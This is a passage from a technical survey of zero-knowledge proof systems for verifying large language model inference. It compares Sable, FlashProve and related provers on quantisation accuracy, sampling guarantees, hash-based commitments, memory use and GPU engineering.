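| | SmoothQuant INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
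| | Sable | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 8.455 | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | SmoothQuant INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| | Sable | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's greedy token differs from the original's at about one position in seven. Most of these positions are near-ties between tokens, since the share of next words predicted correctly falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%. The two models' replies to the same prompt will still often diverge early, even if both are good.

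SmoothQuant also multiplies 8-bit integers but loses much less, so 8-bit products alone do not explain Sable's loss. To find the cause, Solberg made individual steps more precise and measured how much of the perplexity gap disappeared. For Qwen2.5-32B, using 12-bit queries and keys removed 37% of the gap. Computing softmax in floating point, using a finer activation function and keeping 16 bits in one of the feed-forward products made almost no difference. The other 63% comes from steps that these tests did not vary, probably including the 8-bit inputs to the linear layers.

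The causes of the gap differ between models. In Qwen3-32B, the largest cause was rounding the input to the last feed-forward product, and leaving that input unrounded removed 57% of the gap. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 12-bit queries and keys removed the whole gap on the sample tested.

The scale of an attention score combines a query scale and a key scale, and the original calibration left most of Qwen3's normalised keys with only about two useful bits. Dividing the scale better between the two removed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B without making the proof larger, and the table already includes this change. Other improvements would slow proving. Solberg estimates that 12-bit queries and keys would increase Qwen2.5-32B's proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

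Perplexity does not reliably predict task performance. Qwen3-32B has a smaller perplexity gap than Qwen2.5-32B but loses as much accuracy on MMLU and more on GSM8K. Qwen3-32B is less confident in its MMLU answers, so an error of the same size changes more of them. Its GSM8K loss comes mostly from a change in answer style. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a longer, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, and those answers were correct less often.

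### Two smaller reported losses

According to Solberg, Anthropic reports that FlashProve's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Sable's figures are between 11.3% and 17.6%. The comparison is only approximate because FlashProve was tested on a different, much larger model, with 4-bit weights from a third party and texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve also has no results on task benchmarks, so its effect on answer quality is unclear.

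*NanoZK* reports a far smaller loss, a perplexity change below 10⁻⁴, the limit of its measurement precision. This is the effect of its 16-bit tables for softmax, activation functions and normalisation. Solberg's tests suggest that softmax and activation functions also cause little of Sable's loss, so the two results are compatible. The *NanoZK* figure does not show that a large model can switch entirely to small integers without losing accuracy. Its tests also used much smaller models, such as GPT-2 and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA, on texts of 128 tokens.

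### Serving the model that the proof describes

A proof about an integer model does not cover a reply from the original floating-point model. If a provider serves the BF16 model but uses the integer version for the proof, it cannot honestly prove a reply once the two models differ on a token. The provider must therefore serve the integer model.

Solberg wrote software that runs models in integer arithmetic. When Qwen2.5-32B handles one request at a time on a single card, the integer version generates 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for FP8 and 21.0 for BF16. With 32 requests at once, it generates 428.5 tokens per second, or 79% of the FP8 rate. Reading the prompts takes 2.7 times as long as with FP8. Some of this slowdown comes from less optimised kernels and may shrink.

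Occasional proof failures would also be a privacy problem for a system meant to hide the model. Song points out that whether a proof succeeds can depend on hidden values inside the network. If one honest reply in a million failed for numerical reasons, someone who sent a million requests could learn something about those values from the failures. A provider that serves the integer model avoids such mismatches, except on inputs where the model is undefined.

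### Checking samples of the floating-point run

FlashProve-Next leaves the model in its usual floating-point format. Its name resembles that of Anthropic's FlashProve, but Song is an independent researcher. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and permitted rounding error for each type of operation. While the model writes a reply, the provider records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. It then commits to this record and hashes that commitment together with the reply to choose random pieces of the computation.

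For each chosen piece, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is close enough. Rounding errors do not build up over the layers, because every check starts from values the server used.

FlashProve-Next bases its tolerance on the size of the terms before they cancel, because a fixed percentage of the exact answer would reject some honest results. For example, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 in BF16, while the exact answer is 1, so a 1% tolerance would reject it. The absolute values of the terms add up to 513, and one BF16 rounding can change a number by up to 1 part in 256, so FlashProve-Next accepts an error of about 2.

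The tolerance must also apply to single operations, because the worst-case error would compound through several matrix products if the server recorded values only between layers. For a layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Song calculated a typical tolerance about 10⁸⁸ times as large as the layer's change to its input. A check with that tolerance would accept anything. FlashProve-Next therefore records about seven times as many values as a layer-by-layer system would.

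In tests on five models, no honest result fell outside the tolerances. The tests covered 1.85 million blocks from matrix products and expert layers and 1.96 million rows from other operations. In an earlier test, some errors were up to 39 times the tolerance because the software library PyTorch, by default, allowed partial results of long sums in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Changing this setting and computing the final scores in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1% to 3%. Recording the values reduced it by a further 1% to 13% in the latest version.

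The checks detected common ways for a server to save money. When the server secretly used a smaller model, matrix products and other steps making up 82% of the computation were out of tolerance. When it reduced the weights to 8 or 4 bits, 68% of the computation was out of tolerance.

### Where the 315 samples come from

Song divides the work into three pools: computation on the prompt, computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. The guarantee applies when at least half of a pool is wrong. A random sample then misses the wrong part with probability at most 1/2, and k samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

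Because the choices come from a hash, a dishonest provider can change its commitment and retry until the samples suit it. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the service's lifetime and wants the total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰. This requires

2⁶⁴ · 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰,

so k must be at least 104. Half of the permitted error is reserved for other weaknesses in the proof, which raises k to 105. Three pools of 105 samples make 315.

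If the threshold is a share s instead of one half, each sample misses with probability at most 1 − s, and each pool needs 105 · ln 2 / −ln(1 − s) samples, rounded up. This number grows quickly for stricter thresholds (smaller s).

| Share that must be wrong | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
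| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A client can also supply the randomness after receiving the provider's commitment, which makes retries harder. With a weaker target of 2⁻²⁰ and 2³⁰ attempts, 51 samples per pool (153 in total) are enough.

The verifier is not guaranteed to detect alterations below the chosen threshold. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, 105 random samples miss a single altered token about 90% of the time, even though that token can change a "yes" to a "no". A provider that is caught can try again. The tolerance check must also accept any change that affects the result less than ordinary rounding does. In long texts, most earlier tokens receive very little attention, so a substantial share of the computation could be changed without exceeding the tolerance.

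These proofs are still slow, even with sampling. The full 315-sample proof of a 152-token text with Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. A later version with 153 samples took about 570 seconds on a larger card, 103 times as long as generation. Song therefore suggests committing to every reply but proving only about 1% of them. The Qwen3-4B demonstration used six samples, far too few for the stated guarantee.

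### Sampling without a full proof

The verifier can also inspect a sample of a run's intermediate values directly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover stores these values in a Merkle tree, then reveals a small number of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, though the proofs are somewhat larger.

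The method assumes that models which behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues found that this held for the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B. They also tried to construct false values that would pass, for instance by gradient descent, but failed. This is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, since a better attack might succeed.

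A single check may miss a dishonest answer, but repeated checks are more likely to catch one. If each query had a 1% chance of exposing a substituted model, 500 queries would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. The approach therefore suits audits of busy services and of providers who would face penalties if caught. Anchuri and colleagues, several of whom work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, also describe a version with two competing servers. If the servers disagree, a client can identify the correct output in a logarithmic number of rounds.

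A proof system can also combine sampling with an integer model. Song describes an earlier system, SLP, that proved 5 of 163 blocks in a fixed-point version of Llama-2-70B. The fixed-point version's greedy token matched the 32-bit model's about 85% of the time, so users have to accept both a changed model and a statistical guarantee. SLP also needs an outside source of randomness, because a prover could otherwise search for favourable samples in about 12.5 milliseconds.

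### An exact proof or the original model

An integer proof is the better choice when a single answer matters, such as a loan decision or a response to a medical question, because it covers every token and the client can know exactly which model produced the answer. But the provider has to build and serve a slightly less accurate model. The loss of accuracy may well shrink, since better calibration alone removed up to half of it and conventional 8-bit models lose very little.

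Sampling is better suited to checking whether a provider regularly serves a cheaper model than it advertises. The customer keeps the original model's accuracy, and large-scale substitution leaves errors throughout the computation. In principle, the number of samples stays the same as models and replies grow, so the savings should increase with size. No one has shown this with a full set of samples on a large model. FlashProve-Next's overhead factor of 103 on a very small model is higher than Sable's 41 to 50 on a 32-billion-parameter one, although FlashProve-Next also hides the weights.

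A blockchain could not use a guarantee that tolerates errors in just under half of the work, because one false payment is enough to steal money. FlashProve-Next still uses many of the same components as blockchain provers, including Merkle trees, Fiat–Shamir hashing and LogUp. The rounding tolerances and the rules for counting wrong computation had to be developed for neural networks.

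## Small fields, weight commitments and memory

zkLLM and zkGPT compute modulo primes of about 254 bits, as many early blockchain provers did, because they commit to data with elliptic curves. Such commitments are secure only if the curve has an enormous number of points, and that number fixes the size of the field. Neural network values need far less room. An 8-bit weight takes up 32 bytes in a field this large, and multiplying two elements takes about 16 multiplications of 64-bit words, plus the work of reducing the result modulo p.

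Hash-based commitments have no such minimum. Solberg recounts that developers of STARKs, a family of hash-based proofs, have moved from 64-bit to 31-bit primes for speed. An element then fits in a single machine word. The hashes also need no trusted setup, and Razzaq notes that Anthropic expects them to withstand quantum computers, which would break elliptic curves.

FlashProve and Sable both use this design. FlashProve combines the 64-bit Goldilocks prime, 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, with the hash function BLAKE2b, and Sable combines the 31-bit KoalaBear prime with BLAKE3. The two projects also share people with blockchain research. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi among its authors. Both co-wrote WHIR, a recent hash-based commitment, and Chiesa also works at StarkWare.

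A Goldilocks element takes up eight bytes instead of four. In return, sums can grow much larger before they wrap around, and lookups don't need to be split into chunks, as they do in Sable, because no proof has enough of them to reach 2⁶⁴.

### A hash-based commitment, step by step

Working modulo 17, the prover treats the four numbers from the one-neuron example, 3, −2, 5 and 4, as the coefficients of f(X) = 3 − 2X + 5X² + 4X³ and computes f at the eight points ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8. The eight results are the symbols of a Reed–Solomon codeword. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three points, so changing any of the four numbers changes at least five of the eight symbols.

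The prover hashes each pair f(x), f(−x) into one leaf of a Merkle tree and publishes the root. This is the commitment.

To open it, the prover repeatedly folds the data to half its length. The verifier sends a random challenge r, here 3. The prover separates the coefficients of even powers, (3, 5), from those of odd powers, (−2, 4), and computes (1 − r)·(3, 5) + r·(−2, 4), which is (5, 2) modulo 17. The codeword folds along with the data. Each pair a = f(x), b = f(−x) gives one symbol of a shorter codeword,

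(1 − r)·(a + b)/2 + r·(a − b)/(2x),

and this symbol equals the folded polynomial 5 + 2Y at Y = x².

| x | f(x) | f(−x) | Folded symbol | 5 + 2x² modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The prover commits to the shorter codeword before the verifier sends a second challenge, here 4. Applying the same rule to (5, 2) gives −3·5 + 4·2 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The prover sends this number.

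The verifier now checks the folding in random rows. For x = 2, the prover reveals the symbols 0 and 12 with their Merkle paths. The verifier computes 13 from them, compares it with the committed symbol in the shorter codeword, and checks the second fold in the same way. If the prover had sent 11 instead of 10, it would have had to falsify at least one symbol in each pair of the shorter codeword to make the second fold correct, so checking a random row would expose the error at least half the time.

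FRI, the test inside STARKs, uses folding to show that a committed string is close to a codeword. BaseFold also uses folding to open a multilinear extension at any point. In the example, 10 is the value of the data's extension at (3, 4), the point formed by the two challenges. If the verifier needs the value at another point, the prover writes that value as a weighted sum over the data and runs a sumcheck on it. Each sumcheck challenge is also used as a folding challenge. The sumcheck ends with a claim about the extension's value at the challenge point, and the last fold produces that value. BaseFold therefore suits provers built on sumcheck, and Sable uses it. WHIR serves the same purpose but adds redundancy to the code in later rounds, so the verifier needs fewer queries.

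Sable's longest columns have 2²³ values and are encoded as codewords of 2²⁴ symbols. This is the longest codeword the prime allows, because folding needs a set of points that can be repeatedly paired as x and −x, and p − 1 = 2²⁴·127 limits that set to 2²⁴ points. In Solberg's analysis, a false opening passes each query with probability up to about 0.72, so it passes all 153 queries with probability up to about 2⁻⁷³. Before learning the query positions, the prover must also solve a hash puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ attempts, which raises the security to 103 bits. Some other systems use fewer queries by relying on stronger, disputed assumptions about these codes.

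### Why the challenges come from a larger field

A small field is convenient for the data but too small for random challenges. Provers solve this with an extension field, which works much like the complex numbers. For example, −1 has no square root modulo 7, so one can add a new number i with i² = −1. The numbers a + bi then form a field with 49 elements instead of 7.

Sable introduces a number Y with Y⁴ = 3 and writes each challenge as a + bY + cY² + dY³, where a, b, c and d are ordinary 31-bit elements. Multiplying two such numbers directly takes 16 ordinary multiplications. Weights and activations remain single elements, so the prover does extra work only in calculations that involve a challenge.

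The commitment needs a still larger field, with eight coefficients per element. Folding can by chance turn a string that is far from every codeword into one that is close to a codeword. The bound on the probability of this grows with the square of the codeword's length. For a codeword of 2²⁴ symbols, Solberg's formula gives a bound of about 2⁻¹⁶⁴ with eight coefficients and about 2⁻⁴⁰ with four.

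### Reopening secret weights

A rollup's data is mostly public and changes with every batch, while a model provider's weights may be a trade secret and can stay the same for months. There can be billions of weights, and every proof has to open the commitment to them again.

The weights only need to be encoded once. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to 3.4 × 10¹⁰ weight values, including padding, and reuses their encoding in later proofs. These weights make up 29% of all committed values in a proof for 4,096 tokens and 5% in a proof for 16,384 tokens.

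Repeated openings gradually reveal the weights. In the example above, two queries reveal four symbols, and four symbols determine a polynomial with four coefficients, so an observer could calculate the data. Sable's commitment leaks in the same way, only more slowly. A column of 2²³ weights has 2²⁴ symbols, stored in 2²² leaves of four, and any half of the symbols determine the column. Each proof opens 153 random leaves, some of which earlier proofs have already opened. After T proofs, the expected share of leaves that an observer has seen is

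1 − e^(−153T/2²²).

This reaches one half when T = 2²²·ln 2/153, or about 19,000. A service producing a million proofs a day would reveal its model in less than half an hour.

Adding randomness before the encoding prevents this until too many symbols have been revealed. To hide a single number w, the prover can commit to the line w + RX, where R is random. One symbol, the line's value at a non-zero point, reveals nothing about w, but two reveal it completely. In general, k random coefficients protect a column until an observer has seen more than k symbols. The prover therefore has to decide in advance how many times a commitment can be opened safely.

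The same applies to FlashProve's hiding commitment, which has a limit of 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, close to the 16 million Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads 6.5 MB of it once.

This limit adds little computation for the provider. A batch takes about 224 seconds on one H100, so a single card would need almost five years to use up the commitment. A thousand cards would use it up in less than two days, but the 39 minutes of work to renew it would still be negligible. But clients need evidence that each new commitment contains the same weights, because otherwise the provider could switch models at each renewal. Small batches also waste the allowance, since a batch with one request uses as much of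 it as a batch with 24.

Song designed the weight commitment in FlashProve-Next to last indefinitely. The prover checks the opened symbols against the Merkle tree inside the proof instead of sending them to the verifier, so they become part of the secret witness and the verifier learns only that the check succeeded. A provider must first produce a setup proof about the committed model. For Qwen3-0.6B, this proof has 8.67 billion entries, or about 14 per parameter. Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge argument for the latest, more compact version of the prover, and the test of that version on a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights.

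Secret weights must also lie in the permitted range, because oversized ones could cause wrap-around. With an open model, anyone can check the weights' range and recompute Sable's commitment. A closed model would need a separate range proof at each release. Solberg estimates that this proof would take 3.3 × 10¹⁰ lookups, about 5% of the number in one 16,384-token proof, but has not built it.

### 2.4 terabytes of intermediate values

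During ordinary inference, a server can discard most of a layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them. A prover needs them again, because it must commit to the whole witness before it learns the lookup challenges and then use the same values to respond to those challenges.

For 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, the witness contains about 6 × 10¹¹ values of 4 bytes each, or 2.4 terabytes. Encoding doubles this to 4.8 terabytes. In a 254-bit field, the values would take about 19 terabytes before encoding. Solberg's machine had 96 GB of memory on its graphics card and 214 GB of main memory.

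Sable fits the proof into this space by working on one layer at a time and recomputing what it has discarded. In a first pass through the layers in order, the prover computes each layer's witness, encodes it, hashes it and discards it. It keeps only the layer's input, which takes 5 bytes per entry. With 16,384 tokens and 5,120 entries per token, the inputs to all 64 layers take about 27 GB, roughly a ninetieth of the full witness.

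Once the commitments are complete, the prover works backwards from the output. It rebuilds each layer's witness from the stored input, runs that layer's sumchecks and passes the remaining claims to the previous layer. It then rebuilds every witness once more to open the queried positions. Each rebuild takes about 42 milliseconds per layer at 4,096 tokens, so rebuilding every layer twice adds about 5 seconds to a proof that takes 92.5 seconds. Developers also recompute values to save memory when they train neural networks, a technique called activation checkpointing.

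An earlier version of Sable rebuilt each witness twice more because the final opening proof combined data from all layers. The current version combines each layer's columns into one random mixture per column length while the layer is still in memory, and keeps only the mixtures. This made proving 8% to 12.5% faster.

### Mixtures of experts

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), the model's compressed weights take up 232 GB, almost three times the memory of the 80 GB card on which FlashProve runs. The prover keeps the weights in main memory and sends them to the card in layer-sized segments. Pogorelec puts the main memory needed at about 290 GB, and Solberg at about 260 GB.

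Processing many requests together spreads the work of moving the weights. Razzaq reports 17 tokens per second for a single request and 111 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reaches only 123, and Anthropic flags that size as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

FlashProve's proving work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters a token uses rather than all 400 billion. The proof must still establish that the model selected the right experts. In Sable's version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of 128 experts per layer. The prover commits to one selection bit per expert and shows that exactly eight bits are set and that no unselected expert outranks a selected one. Further sumchecks connect each of the token's products to the correct expert's weights. For 4,096 tokens, this model needs half as much graphics memory as Qwen3-32B, which has a similar total size but uses all its parameters for every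 token.

| Prover and model | Tokens | Peak graphics memory | Peak main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 64 | none used | 240.5 GB |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 256 | none used | 532.4 GB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 36.8 GiB | 101 GiB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 71.8 GiB | 175 GiB |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 36.5 GiB | 83 GiB |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 18.1 GiB | 72 GiB |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | 80 GB card | 260–290 GB |

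zkGPT, which builds a single proof for the whole model, needs more memory for 64 tokens of GPT-2 than Sable needs for 4,096 tokens of a model about 260 times as large. Recomputation also has limits. Even a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B becomes too big for Sable's 96 GB card with one text of 32,768 tokens or eight texts of 4,096.

### Dividing a proof into parts

The zkGPT figures come from Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*. On a machine with 192 processor cores, they found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. To address this, they divide the computation into groups of layers, and optionally into stretches of text, and prove each part separately.

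If one proof covers layers 1 to 6 and another covers layers 7 to 12, a cheating prover could feed layer 7 an input that layer 6 never produced. zkComposer prevents this by having both proofs use the same commitment to the values passed between them. The prover makes all such commitments first, one after another, and the individual proofs then no longer depend on each other.

Random masks keep the shared values secret. The model's architecture determines how many times the proofs open each commitment, so the prover can work out in advance how much randomness it needs. The prover makes these commitments anew for every reply, so they don't run out of randomness over repeated use as a weight commitment does.

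zkComposer was 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT with 12 parts running in parallel on 192 cores. Dividing the text as well raised the maximum speedup to 6.84. Running the parts one after another instead reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. A single machine cannot get both benefits in full, because parts running in parallel all need memory at once.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that handles 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Distributing the work over several machines raises its throughput to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs. NanoZK also keeps each proving job small by proving the model layer by layer.

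Dividing the work leaves many separate proofs or claims to check. The neural network compiler ZKTorch uses accumulation to merge claims of the same form before anyone checks them. Suppose the prover claims that one committed list has the value u at some point and another has the value v at the same point. The verifier draws a random γ, and the prover adds γ times the second list to the first. The combined list should then have the value u + γv at that point. If either original claim is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too, so the verifier can do one check instead of two. Products need correction terms because they do not add up as simply. Sable's mixtures of columns use the simple version of this idea.

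### Shrinking the proof by recursion

Blockchain provers routinely use recursion to merge proofs. Recursion can also shrink a single large proof, because the prover publishes only a second, shorter proof that a verifier accepted the first. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, about 460 times the Ethereum Foundation's limit for a block proof.

Most of that proof is opened data. Each query opens every column at four positions, so 153 queries on 32,600 columns of 4-byte symbols come to about 80 MB. Proof size therefore depends more on the number of columns than on the number of values. Solberg cut the number of columns from 84,800 to 32,600 by packing the values into longer columns, though padding increased the number of committed values by 2.5%. Before this packing, shared Merkle paths and other changes, the proof was 360 MiB.

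A more redundant code would shorten the proof further. If codewords were four times as long as the data instead of twice as long, about half as many queries would give the same security, but the prover would have to encode and hash twice as many symbols. Recursion largely avoids this tradeoff because the prover can use the faster, less redundant code for the huge first proof and a more redundant one for the last, which covers much less data.

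Wang's ZK-DeepSeek uses elliptic curves for all its work instead of dividing it this way. This keeps its proofs short but makes proving very slow.

For Sable, the main work in recursion would be hashing. Checking the 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million runs of BLAKE3's basic step, down from 17.8 million in an early version. BLAKE3 works on 32-bit words, which do not fit in a 31-bit field, so Solberg splits each word into four bytes and looks up the results of bitwise operations in tables. One step takes 5,344 committed values, so all 4.2 million would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁰, a fifth as many as the original proof.

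Solberg has built and tested this part. At the measured speed, it would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the original proving time. Blockchain provers usually avoid some of this work by using hash functions designed for finite fields. Solberg kept BLAKE3 to avoid relying on the security of another hash function.

The rest of the recursive prover does not exist yet. It needs circuits for the verifier's 11 million extension-field multiplications, software that turns a run of the verifier into a witness, and a way to split that witness into fixed-size pieces. The outer proofs also have to be zero-knowledge, so that clients see only the final proof and the opened weight symbols stay hidden inside it, as in FlashProve-Next. The recursive layers that shrink the proof would then also let Sable serve closed models.

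## Graphics processors and custom chips as provers

Sable, FlashProve and the fastest Ethereum block provers all run on graphics cards. Blockchain companies paid for much of the early work on proving hardware, but most of that work sped up elliptic-curve arithmetic, which Sable and FlashProve do not use.

### Curve sums, transforms and hashes

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding k copies of a point P gives kP, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover k from P and kP on an ordinary computer. To commit to numbers k₁, …, k_N, a curve-based prover computes k₁P₁ + … + k_N P_N for fixed public points. This sum is a multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), and N is often in the millions.

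Provers usually use Pippenger's algorithm to compute a multi-scalar multiplication, which is a sum of elliptic-curve points each multiplied by a number. For example, writing the multipliers in 13P + 7Q + 14R in base 4 turns the sum into 4·(3P + Q + 3R) + (P + 3Q + 2R). In each bracket, the prover first adds up the points that share a digit, such as P and R in the first bracket. This gives one total per digit, B₁, B₂ and B₃. The prover then computes B₁ + 2B₂ + 3B₃ by adding the running totals B₃, B₃ + B₂ and B₃ + B₂ + B₁. Every step is a point addition, and thousands of processor cores can share the work.

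A number-theoretic transform (NTT) is a Fourier transform in a finite field. It turns a polynomial's coefficients into its values at many points. The polynomial from the commitment example, f(X) = 3 − 2X + 5X² + 4X³, has coefficients 3 and 5 on its even powers and −2 and 4 on its odd powers. At X = 1 the even-power terms add up to 8 and the odd-power terms to 2, so f(1) = 8 + 2 = 10 and f(−1) = 8 − 2 = 6. Each step like this gives two values for one multiplication. A transform of 2²⁶ values repeats the step 2²⁵ times in each of 26 rounds.

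Hash-based provers use the same transform to encode data before they hash it into a Merkle tree.

| Proof system | MSM | NTT | Hashing of committed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halo2 with curve-based commitments | Yes | Yes | No |
| zkLLM, Jolt Atlas | Yes | No | No |
| Sable, FlashProve | No | Yes, for encoding | Yes |

zkLLM, Jolt Atlas and Sable also spend much of their time on sumchecks and lookups, which received little attention in the early hardware work.

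MSM used to take about 70% of the proving time in Groth16, and ZPrize, an industry-sponsored competition, encouraged developers to speed it up. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting libraries on an Nvidia A40 card. At a size of 2²⁶, the best MSM code was about 800 times as fast as a CPU, but the best NTT code was only 24 times as fast. NTTs then took up to 91% of the proving time, partly because the code spent so long copying data to and from the card.

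### What small fields did to curve hardware

A chip for MSMs needs multipliers for numbers of 250 bits or more and circuits for point addition. Sable would not benefit from an MSM chip because it uses no curve points and works with 31-bit numbers. An NTT circuit would still be useful for encoding, but one built for 256-bit numbers would leave most of its multiplier unused.

MSM hardware would give only a limited speedup even for neural network provers that use elliptic curves. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Opening commitments, the step that relies on MSMs, took 36% of the proving time for 1,024 tokens and 26% for 2,048. The share spent recomputing the model's intermediate values grew from 32% to 44%. If the openings took no time, the 2,048-token proof would be only about a third faster.

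Xia and colleagues also tried adding Pippenger's algorithm to zkLLM's openings. This made the whole proof, which takes about 29 seconds, 1.3 seconds slower. The three large openings took about as long as before, and the three small ones took 33% longer because the algorithm has a fixed setup time. Pippenger's algorithm was fastest on blockchain benchmarks with millions of points, but it did not speed up these smaller sums.

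Speeding up sumcheck alone has a similar limit. A system called Chimera runs sumchecks almost eight times as fast as its baseline, but produces whole proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because commitments then take up most of the proving time.

### The libraries and a direct test

Developers can get ready-made graphics-card code from libraries such as sppark and ICICLE. SP1-GPU, the library behind Succinct's zkVM SP1, builds on sppark. In tests by Verma and colleagues, sppark had the fastest MSM for up to about a million points, but they left out ICICLE because its graphics-card code was not open source. Xia and colleagues tested ICICLE, but its public release had no graphics-card NTT for Goldilocks, the field that FlashProve uses.

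Solberg compared SP1-GPU with Sable's own code on the same card, using operations of the same size.

| Operation | SP1-GPU | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding 26 columns of 2²³ values | 10.2 ms | 6.1 ms |
| Sumcheck of a product with 2²⁴ terms | 1.17 ms | 1.50 ms |
| One layer of a lookup proof, 2²⁴ fractions | 3.54 ms | 3.28 ms |
| One layer of a lookup proof, 2²⁰ fractions | 0.27 ms | 0.61 ms |

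The sumcheck times are not quite comparable, because Sable's include hashing each message to get the next challenge and SP1-GPU's do not. This hashing also takes up most of Sable's time on the small lookup layer. Solberg concluded that none of the tested libraries would make the whole prover faster. But the results are close enough to suggest that a neural network prover could start from a blockchain library without losing much speed on these operations.

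Sable may have roots in blockchain hardware. ICICLE comes from Ingonyama, an Israeli company that set out to build chips for zero-knowledge proofs. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, thanks Omer Shlomovits and Miki Asa in the Sable paper. CTech names Shlomovits as Ingonyama's chief executive and co-founder, and The Org's *Ingonyama* lists a Michael Asa, apparently the same person as Miki, as chief technology officer. Yuval Domb, who wrote the paper on small-field sumchecks with Thaler and Suyash Bagad, co-authored MoonMath's earlier work on video-generating models, *LiteAttention* (Shmilovich, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The companies are probably linked, but these overlaps don't establish that MoonMath grew out of Ingonyama.

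### Keeping the work on the card

Sable's largest engineering gains came from reducing communication between the graphics card and the host, the ordinary processor that controls it. In a non-interactive sumcheck, the prover must hash each round's message to get the challenge it needs for the next round. If the host does the hashing, the card has to send it the message and wait for the challenge in every round, and a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B needs several thousand rounds.

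Sable therefore keeps the transcript, the running hash of all messages, on the card. The routine that computes a round also hashes the result and derives the next challenge. Solberg first used one thread for each hash step, then spread the step over a group of threads, which cut the time per round from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds. The values the prover claims can stay on the card too, because only the verifier checks them. The host no longer has to wait for results while the card proves a layer.

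Removing these waits also let Sable replay layers. The middle layers of a transformer have the same shape, so their proofs use the same sequence of routines on different data. Sable records the sequence for one layer as a CUDA graph, a list of operations that the card can repeat without separate instructions from the host. For each of 61 other layers, it then copies in the weights and inputs and replays the graph. Solberg's software for running the model uses CUDA graphs as well, to generate tokens.

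| Change | Size of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden waits for the host | 8 layers, 4,096 tokens | 22.0 s | 20.8 s |
| Keep the transcript on the card for the whole layer | 8 layers, 4,096 tokens | 18.1 s | 16.7 s |
| Replay identical layers | 64 layers, 4,096 tokens | 133 s | 106 s |
| Replay identical layers | 64 layers, 16,384 tokens | 503 s | 497 s |
| Hash the transcript in sequence instead of as a tree | 64 layers, 4,096 tokens | 96.6 s | 93.1 s |

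Replay helps much less with long texts because they already keep the card busy. The recorded graphs also take up memory, and for Qwen3-32B they no longer fit on the card at 16,384 tokens.

Faster arithmetic brought further gains. Multiplying two elements of the extension field involves several sums of products, and Solberg reduced each sum modulo p only once, at the end. This raised throughput from 255 to 371 billion multiplications per second, although no gain was expected from the instruction count. Other ideas failed in practice. Using PyTorch's compiler, for example, cut the time to rebuild a layer's intermediate values from 42.6 to 34.2 milliseconds, but made complete proofs slower and increased their memory use by 9.5 GiB.

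### Bandwidth, waiting and integer arithmetic

Different parts of a proof run into different hardware limits. Sable's large lookup rounds use 83% to 88% of the card's memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic would hardly help. The sumchecks that also check a layer's equations do so much arithmetic on each value that the card's computing units are the limit.

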